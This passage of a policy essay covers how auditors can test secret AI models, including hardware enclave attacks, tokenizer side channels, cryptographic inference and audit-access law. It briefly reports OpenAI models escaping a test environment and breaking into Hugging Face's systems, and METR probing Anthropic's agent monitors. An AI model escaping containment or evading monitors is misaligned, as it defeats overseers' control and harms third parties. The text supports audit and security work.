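Intel and AMD consider these physical attacks outside what they promised to protect against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said the same about Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and planned no fixes for either. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update could change how its existing chips encrypt memory.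 *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic.

The makers' position is consistent, but it leaves a gap for the most capable models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that RAND's two highest security levels call for enclaves that protect against physical attacks. The industry's goal is to make breaking into an enclave cost more than it is worth. A $1,000 device costs very little compared with a model that took tens of millions of dollars to train, so locks and guards have to provide most of the deterrent.

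### Attacks using only software

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) broke the attestation of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware, which an operator can do remotely.

AMD's chips derive a different attestation key for each firmware version from a single root secret. This should stop a machine with old, flawed firmware from producing a valid attestation report for a newer version. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret, which lets an attacker sign a valid report for any version. Trask and colleagues rely on auditors being able to reject firmware that is too old, but a compromised Milan machine can pass that check with old firmware.

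AMD published a notice about the first stage of the attack in May 2026. Shen and Qin quote AMD as replying that the second stage required no action because the attack depends on a flaw disclosed earlier. This isn't very reassuring, since that flaw is in code built permanently into the chip. The safest course for an audit is to reject Milan processors altogether, the only generation on which the researchers demonstrated the attack.

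Other software flaws have been easier to fix. Shen and Qin describe StackWarp, a 2026 attack that lets a malicious host corrupt data or redirect programs inside an AMD enclave, and AMD has issued updates for flaws of this type. More flaws will probably appear. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports bugs in Intel's firmware and describes an attempt to search for them with Google's Gemini.

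### How an enclave can leak prompts

An enclave can also leak information while its encryption works as intended. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) recovered prompts to language models from Intel TDX without reading any encrypted memory. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table. The host can't see the table's contents, but it can infer the words by detecting which parts of memory the tokenizer uses.

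In tests with 500 short questions to each of two small models, the text recovered by the attack scored an average of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3, where 100% is a perfect match. It was perfect for 287 of the Llama questions and 316 of the Gemma questions. Protecting the GPU doesn't help, because the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Each model ran alone on a single processor core, and the attacker first had to spend about six hours mapping the table with thousands of its own prompts. An audit enclave that accepts prompts only from the auditor would make this mapping harder, although the researchers also describe faster ways to do it. A successful attack would especially damage a threshold audit, because the harmful answers submitted for scoring would leak along with the prompts.

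Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and several companies that use enclaves for AI, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in November 2025. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent the attack by following its guidelines when they write software that runs inside the enclave. AMD responded in its own *TDXRay* that the techniques are known and out of scope.

The researchers also tested a defence, a lookup table that uses memory in the same pattern whatever the text. Lookups took 53 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds per token, which is negligible beside the time a large model takes to run. They measured this on a desktop processor, outside an enclave. *OTRO* (2026) explores a similar defence. An auditor could also convert its text to tokens on its own computer if the developer shares the tokenizer.

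Researchers have studied similar leaks of model weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) deals with recovering a neural network's weights from memory-access patterns. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted memory. But according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), nobody has systematically studied the leaks specific to language models in enclaves, such as those from the stored results of earlier tokens. The lack of a published attack that extracts a large language model's weights through such leaks is therefore only weak evidence that those weights are safe.

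Encryption hides what a message contains but not when it is sent or roughly how long it is, and these can also give away information. If an enclave sends each reply as soon as the model finishes it, the host can estimate the reply's length. Refusals are often short, so a developer hosting the audit might be able to guess how many harmful requests its model refused. The enclave can prevent this by holding the results until the end of the audit and padding them to a fixed size. An audit that exports only one number per response reveals little this way, although its running time could still suggest how much text it scored.

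### What a break would mean for an audit

Exposed memory puts any data that passes through it at risk. This includes the prompts, unless the auditor encrypts them so that only the GPU can read them, and the weights, if the main processor decrypts them before passing them to the GPU. Reading all the weights this way could be slow, especially for an attacker who can only recognise repeated values.

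A stolen attestation key is more dangerous because it lets an attacker forge attestations. The developer's key system releases the decryption key for the weights to any enclave with a valid attestation, so the attacker could pose as an approved enclave and decrypt the whole model. A dishonest developer could also use a forged attestation to deceive the auditor. It could receive the secret prompts on an ordinary computer, run a safer model than the one it sells, and return results that appear to come from the agreed test.

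Chuang and colleagues showed that a forger can use a key stolen from one Intel processor to attest to software on any other, so the key doesn't have to come from the machine used in the audit. The parties therefore need to check which chip produced an attestation and where that chip is, as well as whether it is genuine.

### Who controls the machine?

Physical attacks matter most when the party with a motive to cheat also holds the machine. The table shows how the risk varies with who hosts the machine.

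| Host | Who could attack the machine directly | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer or its staff | The prompts and the honesty of the results |
| Neutral cloud | Cloud staff, or someone who bribes or hacks them | The weights, the prompts and the results |
| Auditor | The auditor, its staff or an intruder | The weights |

The Gemini trial ran on the developer's own cloud, so the auditors were much more exposed than Google was. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with the test, and tampering would have risked serious damage to its reputation. But an audit should ideally not depend on that deterrent.

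Hosting the machine at the auditor's premises reverses the problem, because the developer must then rely on the auditor's security. Even an honest auditor may have weaker locks, fewer guards and less experience of hardware attacks than a large cloud company. A developer would have good reason to refuse this arrangement for a valuable model.

A neutral cloud is the best of the three arrangements if neither party has influence over it. More secrets are at risk there, but the people with physical access have less reason to want them. However, KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to a server. If the parties can't agree on a neutral host, a breach is easier to recover from when the developer hosts, because an auditor can write new prompts but a developer can't take back stolen weights. With developer hosting, though, the auditor would have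 to accept weaker evidence that the test was honest.

### How well do the defences work?

Physical security is the main defence against interposers, because someone has to install the device, but it is hard to prove to an outsider that a machine is in a secure place. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks, or lists of approved processors known to be in secure buildings. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show which data centre a protected machine is in, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for machines. None of the published audit trials reports testing these measures against a physical attack. The measures also help little if the developer owns the data centre, because proving that the machine is there doesn't protect it from the developer.

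Firmware updates have a mixed record. AMD fixed a flaw that let attackers load malicious processor code, and says an enclave's user can verify the fix through attestation. In December 2025, it also released updates against the physical attack described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered the attack out of scope. But Battering RAM defeated the fixes for BadRAM, and the Milan attack shows that even a report of up-to-date firmware can be false.

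Nobody has yet published an audit of secret weights on a neutral company's cloud. The 2024 pilot on Microsoft's cloud used a public model, so it didn't show how well the arrangement would protect a valuable one from theft.

Using enclaves from several makers helps against some attacks. If the parties run the same test on Intel and AMD machines and compare the results, a flaw in one maker's firmware isn't enough to fake both results. But the weights and prompts are then in two places, and a leak from either would expose them. TEE.fail also worked against both makers, so an attacker with access to both machines might be able to use similar equipment on each.

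Short sessions give an attacker less time to observe the model. In the TDXRay experiments, restarting the program forced the attacker to map the table again, so a fresh enclave for each test should make that attack harder. But nobody has tested how short a session would need to be, and short sessions wouldn't help against a forged attestation, because an attacker could steal the key weeks before the audit begins.

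## Can cryptography replace trust in the hardware?

An enclave has to decrypt the weights and prompts inside a machine, and attacks on enclaves show that a determined owner of that machine can break the enclave's protection. Three cryptographic methods work on ordinary computers and need no trusted chip. In 2026, two of them became fast enough to process a short text in about two minutes or less with models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, which would make a threshold audit of a small model practical. But the most capable models are much larger, and each method protects only some of the secrets in an audit.

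### Splitting secrets into shares

Secure multi-party computation splits every secret number into random-looking pieces, called shares, and sends them to different computers. Suppose the developer's secret is 7, the auditor's is 5, and all sums wrap around at 100, so that 207 becomes 7. Each side picks two shares at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its secret.

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Total |
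|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's shares of 7 | 62 | 81 | 64 | 207, which becomes 7 |
| Auditor's shares of 5 | 30 | 18 | 57 | 105, which becomes 5 |
| Each server's sum | 92 | 99 | 21 | 212, which becomes 12 |

Each server adds the two numbers it holds, and the three results add up to 12. No server learns the 7 or the 5, because a single share could belong to any secret.

Multiplication is harder. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which each of three servers holds two of the three shares of every number. Multiplying two shared numbers means adding up nine smaller products, one for each pair of shares, and each server calculates three of them from the shares it holds. The servers then exchange disguised versions of their results to prepare for the next step. A model has many layers of multiplications, so these exchanges create a lot of network traffic.

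In an audit, the developer would submit its weights and the auditor its prompts, both as secret shares, and the auditor would receive only the agreed result. But any two of PUMA's three servers could pool their shares and recover everything. If the developer and the auditor each ran one server, the developer would have to be sure that the operator of the third would never collude with the auditor, and that no attacker would compromise both of their servers.

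PUMA also assumes that every server follows the rules. Protocols that catch cheating usually need more communication. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) estimated that training an eight-layer image model this way could take up to 5 petabytes of traffic and cost $450,000 in network fees. An audit only has to run a model, which takes far less traffic. Newer systems include Mosformer (2025), a three-party design for large models that is meant to withstand cheating (cited in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, 2026). But no protocol of this kind can verify by itself that the developer submitted the right weights.

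### Running the model on an encrypted prompt

Homomorphic encryption needs no third party. The auditor encrypts its prompt, the developer runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and the auditor decrypts the result. Adding or multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum or product, so the developer can do the arithmetic without learning the prompt or the answer, even if it inspects its own servers' hardware. This is a stronger guarantee than any enclave gives.

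Each multiplication uses up part of a limited budget. To continue, the developer has to refresh the encrypted numbers in a step called bootstrapping. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this step took about 19 milliseconds on one H100 GPU. A language model needs a great many of these refreshes.

Existing systems protect users from a cloud company, and they fit an audit imperfectly. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, an open-source system for running Llama 3 8B on encrypted text. They treat the model's weights as public and assume that the server runs the right model. Their user also does the first step of the calculation, which replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table that is part of the weights. For Llama 3 8B, this table holds 128,256 × 4,096 numbers, or about 525 million, over 6% of the model. A developer would have to give the table to the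 auditor or do the lookup under encryption.

The end of the calculation raises a similar problem. You et al. checked their results on the model's final internal values, before the layer that turns them into logits. The developer would have to apply that layer without knowing which tokens the auditor cares about. It could send back all the logits, but a developer worried about its final layer would least want to do that. Or it could pick out the right ones under encryption. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) shows that a server can select a token and look up its numbers without decrypting anything, but the system is very slow.

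### Proving what a fixed model computed

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes a commitment, a string computed from the weights that fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model normally and proves that the output came from the committed weights, without showing them. If the developer later changes a weight, it can no longer produce a valid proof for that commitment.

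Checking a proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation. An old method for checking multiplication by hand illustrates the idea. For 347 × 862 = 299,114, dividing each number by 9 leaves remainders of 5, 7 and 8. Since 5 × 7 = 35 also leaves a remainder of 8, the answer passes. A wrong answer would still pass about one time in nine. Proof systems reduce that chance to practically zero by testing random combinations of the numbers in a calculation, drawn from a very large range.

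*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the design closest to a threshold audit. The auditor first chooses what to measure and what range of results is acceptable. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the developer has committed to its weights, so the developer can't adjust the model to pass. The developer then runs the model and sends the result with a proof. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and the result is in range.

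By default, the system measures the model's loss, which is the total log-probability of the chosen tokens with the sign reversed. If it counts only the answer's tokens, the loss can be used directly for a threshold audit. A probability limit of 0.001 corresponds to a loss of 6.91, and the model passes if its loss is higher. In the earlier example, the answer beginning with "Sure" has a probability of 0.00009, which gives a loss of 9.32, so the model would pass.

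The developer has to read the test texts to run the model on them. The commitment stops the developer from training the audited model against those texts, but the developer could still use them to train its next model, so the auditor would need new texts for each audit.

A cryptographic proof gives the auditor near-certainty about which weights produced the result, while statistical tests for substituted models give only probabilities. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presents proofs designed to catch providers that secretly serve a smaller model. But a developer could still commit to a safer model than the one it sells, unless it also had to prove that some of its answers to customers came from the committed model.

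### Why language models are hard

The most obvious difficulty is the memory and time that encrypted computation requires. Normally, the weights of Llama 3 8B take up about 16 GB, and a GPU processes a short prompt in a fraction of a second. Fan and colleagues needed 58.9 GiB of GPU memory and about six minutes for 128 tokens under homomorphic encryption.

The other difficulty is that these methods are built around addition and multiplication, but language models also use other operations. *NanoZK* (2026) identifies softmax, activation functions and normalization as hard to translate. Softmax, for example, requires exponentials and division. The model uses it to convert the final logits into probabilities and, in every layer, to set how much each token attends to the others.

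PUMA replaces the exponential $e^x$ with

$$\left(1 + \frac{x}{32}\right)^{32}$$

which takes only five squarings. At $x = -1$, this gives 0.362 instead of 0.368. At $x = -10$, it gives 0.0000062 instead of 0.0000454, about seven times too small. Errors like these do little harm inside the model, where such small values hardly count, and PUMA produced the same text as ordinary LLaMA 7B in a test. They would ruin an audit of rare outputs if the final step used the same formula. PUMA also stores only 18 binary digits after the point, so a probability of one in a million would become zero.

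An auditor that receives the logits can calculate exact probabilities on its own computer, but it then learns much more about the model than it would from one probability. If the developer wants to release only that probability, the cryptographic protocol has to compute an accurate softmax, which takes extra computation.

Systems based on homomorphic encryption approximate these functions with polynomials, which are accurate only over a range measured in advance on sample text. Fan and colleagues found that two large collections of ordinary text gave similar ranges overall. Because this doesn't guarantee that every input will stay within range, they added safety margins and checks. Auditors often use deliberately strange prompts, which seem more likely than most to fall outside that range.

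Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, so a system has to scale up every fraction and round it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues show how this can cause errors, using an example with two options. Their exponentials are 0.5 and 1, so their probabilities should be one-third and two-thirds. In thousandths, the exponentials are 500 and 1,000, and their sum is 1,500. Dividing each by the sum and rounding gives 0 and 1, which represent probabilities of 0 and 0.001. Multiplying by another 1,000 before dividing gives 333 and 667, the correct probabilities in thousandths. Any probability below 0.0005 would still round to zero, so an audit of rare tokens would need a finer scale.

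Finer scales make proofs slower to generate. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved one training step of an image classifier, making the scale eight times finer increased the proving time from 47.5 to 328.3 seconds.

Softmax also takes up most of the proving time in newer systems. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues' proofs took 41 to 59 seconds. Softmax accounted for 56–64% of that time, while the large multiplications by the weights took only 4 to 6 seconds. Attention compares every token with every other, so for a 512-token text with 32 sets of comparisons per layer, softmax has to process over 8 million values in each layer.

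### What it costs now

PUMA was the first system to run a model as large as LLaMA 7B on shares. With an eight-token prompt, it took 200 seconds to produce one token, and the servers exchanged 1.8 GB of data. The traffic roughly doubled when the prompt grew from four tokens to eight, so a 128-token text would need at least 29 GB if that rate continued.

A year later, the zkLLM system extended zero-knowledge proofs to models with 13 billion parameters. According to *DiFR* (2025), zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to Llama 2 13B and 803 seconds to prove one run. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) puts the ordinary running time at under 0.1 seconds per token. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a later test on the 7-billion-parameter version, in which zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and the verifier took 2.4 seconds to check it.

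In an audit, a single 803-second zkLLM proof can cover about 2,000 tokens, because a model computes the probability of every token in a finished text in one run. The developer also commits to a model only once. *DiFR* repeats an estimate of 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token reply, which is far too pessimistic for an audit. General-purpose tools can be much slower than zkLLM. *DiFR* reports about 2,646 seconds per token on Llama 2 7B for a compiler that appears to be *ZKTorch* (2025).

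Homomorphic encryption improved quickly in 2026. *Cachemir* (2026) estimated about 1.6 minutes per new token for Llama 3 8B, based on timings of the separate parts. By November, You et al. could run the same model on a 128-token prompt in 85 seconds on one GPU and under 22 seconds on eight. Earlier reported times for a rival system, Sylph, were 116 seconds on one GPU and 20 seconds on eight.

| System | Method | Model and task | Time | Hardware | Data exchanged |
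|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Shares | LLaMA 7B, one new token after eight | 200 s | Three 128-thread servers | 1.8 GB |
| zkLLM | Proof | Llama 2 13B, 2,048 tokens | 803 s | One A100 | Proof under 200 kB |
| *Cachemir* | Encrypted prompt | Llama 3 8B, each new token | 97 s (estimate) | One A100 | Encrypted input and result |
| Fan and colleagues | Encrypted prompt | Llama 3 8B, 128 tokens | 366 s | One H100 | Encrypted input and result |
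| Kanpak and Unat | Encrypted prompt | GPT-2 small, each new token | 544 s, after 4,630 s for the prompt | One H100 | Encrypted input and result |
| You and colleagues | Encrypted prompt | Llama 3 8B, 128 tokens | 85 s, or 21.6 s on eight GPUs | RTX PRO 6000 | Encrypted input and result |
| Liang and colleagues | Proof | 13-billion-parameter model, 512 tokens | 131 s | One A100 | Proof of 17–20 MiB for the 1.1–1.5B models |

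Liang and colleagues got the 131 seconds in the last row by timing the operations separately on made-up numbers of the right size and adding up the results, not by timing a complete proof of a real 13-billion-parameter model. At their rates, committing to a model of that size would take about another half an hour, but only once.

The table also omits the best figures for shares. *FuseFSS* (2026) runs a two-server version on modern GPUs, which should be much faster than PUMA's processors. It reports preparation separately from the run itself, because the servers need new cryptographic keys for every run. Comparisons with other systems have to include both.

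The scoring audit described earlier had 75,000 prompts and answers. If each pair fitted into 128 tokens, the system from You and colleagues would need about 1,800 GPU-hours to process them with Llama 3 8B, leaving out the final layer. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $3,600. Proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 2,700 GPU-hours and cost around $5,500. Ordinary scoring would cost about $9, and an enclave would add at most a few dollars. The cryptographic versions are hundreds of times more expensive, but some auditors could afford them.

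For a larger model, the cost could be prohibitive. If proving time grew in proportion to size, a model with 744 billion parameters, like the one in Pour Demain's enclave trial, would take about two hours per text, and the audit would cost over $300,000. These estimates may be too high, because in Liang and colleagues' tests a model 104 times larger took only 8.3 times as long. But the largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the pattern continues for much larger models.

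Homomorphic encryption has another drawback for models that use only some of their weights for each token. The text determines which weights are used, so a server that has only the encrypted text can't identify which ones to skip and would probably have to use them all.

Hidden reasoning would require even more computation. At *Cachemir*'s speed, generating one 1,000-token chain of reasoning would take about 27 hours, and estimating a rare answer's probability could take 10,000 chains. With zero-knowledge proofs, the developer could generate the chains at normal speed and prove them afterwards. It would also have to prove that it had chosen the tokens at random, or it could keep generating chains and report only the harmless ones. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use a public source of random numbers to fix the order of a model's training data, and a similar source might work here.

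Some systems gain speed by giving up part of the protection. *PermLLM* (2024) combines cryptography with random shuffling of the model's internal values, and reports private use of a 6-billion-parameter model within 3 seconds. Schemes that rely on scrambling need careful scrutiny, because *Hidden No More* (2025), by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, broke some that scrambled values instead of encrypting them. Researchers still propose new kinds of scrambling, as in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026), but an auditor with dangerous prompts would be safer with encryption.

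The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* makes its proofs in milliseconds by relying on assumptions about how models behave. But each proof includes some of the model's weights, so the method doesn't suit a developer that wants to keep all of them secret.

### Proposals designed for audits

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) proposes that developers publish test results with a proof of each answer and a fingerprint of the weights, so that anyone can check that one fixed model produced all the results. The paper's tool converts many kinds of model automatically and was demonstrated on simple classifiers, an image generator and two small language models.

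The larger of the two language models had only 250,000 parameters. Proving a single token took 2,781 seconds and required a 219 GB key file, although checking the proof took less than three seconds. South and colleagues acknowledged that these requirements ruled out frontier models. The 2026 figures are far better.

Their most useful idea for an audit is to let a company serve customers at normal speed and prove an answer only when someone challenges it. If a company secretly used another model for 10% of its answers, 30 random challenges would have a 96% chance of catching it. At Liang and colleagues' speed, 30 proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model would take a little over an hour. The company would need to record the random choices behind each answer and allow for small differences between its normal arithmetic and the whole-number arithmetic used in the proof.

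Waiwitlikhit and colleagues went further with ZkAudit. A developer first proves that it trained the committed weights on a committed dataset. Auditors can then request any calculation on the weights and data, and receive the result with a proof. Examples include checking for copyrighted training material and checking whether a social media company is suppressing certain posts.

They tested the system on image classifiers and small recommendation models, with costs as low as $108 and $10 respectively. It keeps the weights and data secret but reveals the architecture, which many developers also want to protect. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that proving how a large language model was trained is much harder. A threshold audit doesn't need that proof, because it only tests what the finished model does.

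*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties won't trust hardware and want evidence that others can check later. It recommends enclaves where the parties trust the hardware, and spot checks for services that handle many requests. This division seems sensible for small models. For the largest ones, the lower cost of enclaves is still a reason to use them even when the parties doubt the hardware.

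### What the results reveal, and who judges them

None of these methods limits what an auditor can learn about the model from the logits it receives. Dong and colleagues state that PUMA can't defend against attacks based on its results. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the result it certifies, but if that result is a complete set of logits, the auditor can still use them to infer the model's width and facts about its final layer.

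Homomorphic encryption also removes a safeguard by hiding the auditor's queries from the developer, who then can't tell a safety test from an attempt to collect training data for an imitation of the model. The developer can still count the queries, so it would have to rely on a strict limit on their number or build limits on the output into the encrypted calculation.

Releasing only a verdict would reveal much less, but the proof would also have to cover the scoring. South and colleagues describe two options. If the developer publishes every output with its proof, anyone can compute the score, but they can also use the outputs for other purposes, such as training an imitation of the model. If the developer keeps the outputs secret, it has to prove that it scored them correctly, and somebody has to check the scoring code. Otherwise the proof shows only that the model produced some outputs,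 and the auditor has to trust the developer about whether they were harmful.

When the auditor has chosen the answer, judging it only requires comparing its total log-probability with the limit. The auditor sees that total in Liang and colleagues' design, and hiding it would require proving the comparison too. That should add little work, since the final layer took at most 1.5% of the proving time and simple calculations on its output take little longer.

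Judging replies that the model writes itself takes much more computation. The judge is usually another language model, so the developer would have to prove the judge's run as well as the model's for every reply. If the judge were as large as the model under test, this would roughly double the computation. To run the judge, the developer would also need to know how it works, and could then train future models to get past it.

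## What access do laws, standards and companies give auditors now?

An auditor needs either the developer's consent or a legal right before it can use any of these interfaces, enclaves or proofs. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand almost any kind of access to a model, but auditors acting on their own can't use that power. They depend on agreements with developers, and under the most ambitious recent agreements, auditors work inside the company.

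### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce its powers to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026. According to its *Article 92* page, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, may test a model if the developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the EU AI Act, or to investigate EU-wide risks. A request for access must include its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and a developer that refuses can face a fine.

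Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. It lets the Commission ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The list doesn't name logits, but anyone who can run the weights or inspect the model's state can read them.

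The regulation also forbids technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation" and lets the Commission set minimum requirements for speed and throughput. If the Commission wanted to measure rare outputs, a developer would struggle to defend an API that returned only the top five tokens or allowed only a few calls a day.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record its tests, to the extent that the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. For outside evaluators, Hurel and colleagues' Google-supported report for RUSI instead recommends that developers log and review their sessions. The difference is reasonable, since a developer has more cause to worry about data theft by a private contractor than by a regulator. But the Commission would find it hard to confirm that logging had stopped on servers the developer runs, and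 an attested enclave would give it better evidence.

Outside auditors can share in these powers if the Commission appoints them as independent experts. They must keep business secrets confidential, and the Commission has to assess their information security first. The developer may object to a particular expert if it gives reasons. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with this or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts could count against the most experienced candidates, though they don't automatically disqualify anyone. For example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says it has worked with all the frontier labs on evaluations before release.

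### The code that names logits

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Appendix 3.4 covers the access that model evaluators should have, including access to logits, activations, gradients and chains of thought where appropriate.

Readers of the code disagree about which evaluators this covers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes it as a provision for in-house evaluators and asks that outsiders get equivalent access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says that signatories will give the same access to independent external evaluators. The second reading seems more natural because, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), under Appendix 3.5 signatories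 are to have qualified outsiders conduct evaluations "pursuant to Appendix 3", which includes Appendix 3.4.

Even on the generous reading, the auditor gets logits only where they are "appropriate", which the glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer could argue that logits aren't necessary for studying common failures because the auditor can sample replies, but that argument is much weaker for an output that appears once in a million replies.

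The glossary allows for three standards of appropriateness: best practice, the state of the art, and innovative methods that go further. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues match these standards to their access levels, AL1 to AL3. If the two lists run in the same order, giving auditors log-probabilities is state of the art and giving them full logits goes beyond it.

These standards can change over time, and developers have some control over what counts as best practice. The code defines best practice as the methods accepted as the best available "amongst providers" of the most capable models, so access that every provider withholds cannot qualify, even if auditors find it useful. The state of the art depends instead on the forefront of research, governance and technology, which gives regulators more room to influence how quickly it advances. Apollo Research wants governments to publish guidelines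 on what state-of-the-art access means.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code doesn't require external evaluators when a developer has shown that its model is comparably safe to an existing one, or when the developer can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The AI Office can already obtain some of the facts that developers fear logits will reveal. Signatories to the code must keep a detailed description of each model's architecture and give it to the office on request. The office should therefore be able to learn a model's width, though a private auditor may not. The code treats theft of the weights much more seriously, as a cybersecurity breach that signatories must generally report within five days of learning that their model was involved.

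### American laws and a voluntary standard

As Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote it, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Each year, developers must also hire a third party to audit their compliance with that section of the law. An auditor could do much of this by reading documents and interviewing staff. Token probabilities would matter mainly if a developer had promised in its framework to keep the probability of some output below a limit.

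Government purchasing might have more influence on access. Apollo Research suggests that, under the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the US government could standardise the evaluations it requires for frontier models it buys for high-stakes uses. Developers would then have a commercial reason to give evaluators the access needed for those tests.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets out minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Such disclosure would let readers see whether an auditor calculated a reported low probability from log-probabilities or estimated it from a few thousand replies.

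### Auditors inside the company

The main alternative to technical barriers is an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and the developer relies on supervision, contracts and physical security to protect them instead of a sealed chip. Regulators already use on-site inspections in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

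METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that, even on site, the evaluators didn't have black-box access to the model involved, so they couldn't query it, and they couldn't directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

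Later pledges were much broader. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the first four organisations. The table draws on Transluce's own account and on OpenAI's descriptions as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

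| Assessor | What it will examine | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Training runs and alignment, using tools that analyse model internals | Model internals |
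| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and safety documents |

None of these descriptions mentions logits. An assessor that can run its own code on a checkpoint could presumably read them anyway, and Goodfire's tools work at a deeper level of the model. An assessor that can only sample from a checkpoint has the same difficulty with rare outputs as an ordinary customer. This may be less of a problem for METR's task, because METR can search a large stock of transcripts from training instead of generating every example itself.

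Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce gets six weeks, starting in early December, with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce has promised to report which requests OpenAI declined. A threshold audit could therefore begin with a request for log-probabilities.

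Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

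### Who controls publication?

Developers have generally had final approval over what outside evaluators publish about unreleased models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts, which required evaluators to submit publications for written approval. The contracts treated unreleased models "and outputs thereof" as confidential, and log-probabilities would almost certainly count as outputs. Some confidentiality duties ended after two years, but the duty to protect trade secrets lasted as long as they remained trade secrets. An auditor that worked out a model's width from its logits would probably have to keep it confidential indefinitely.

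For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its public report.

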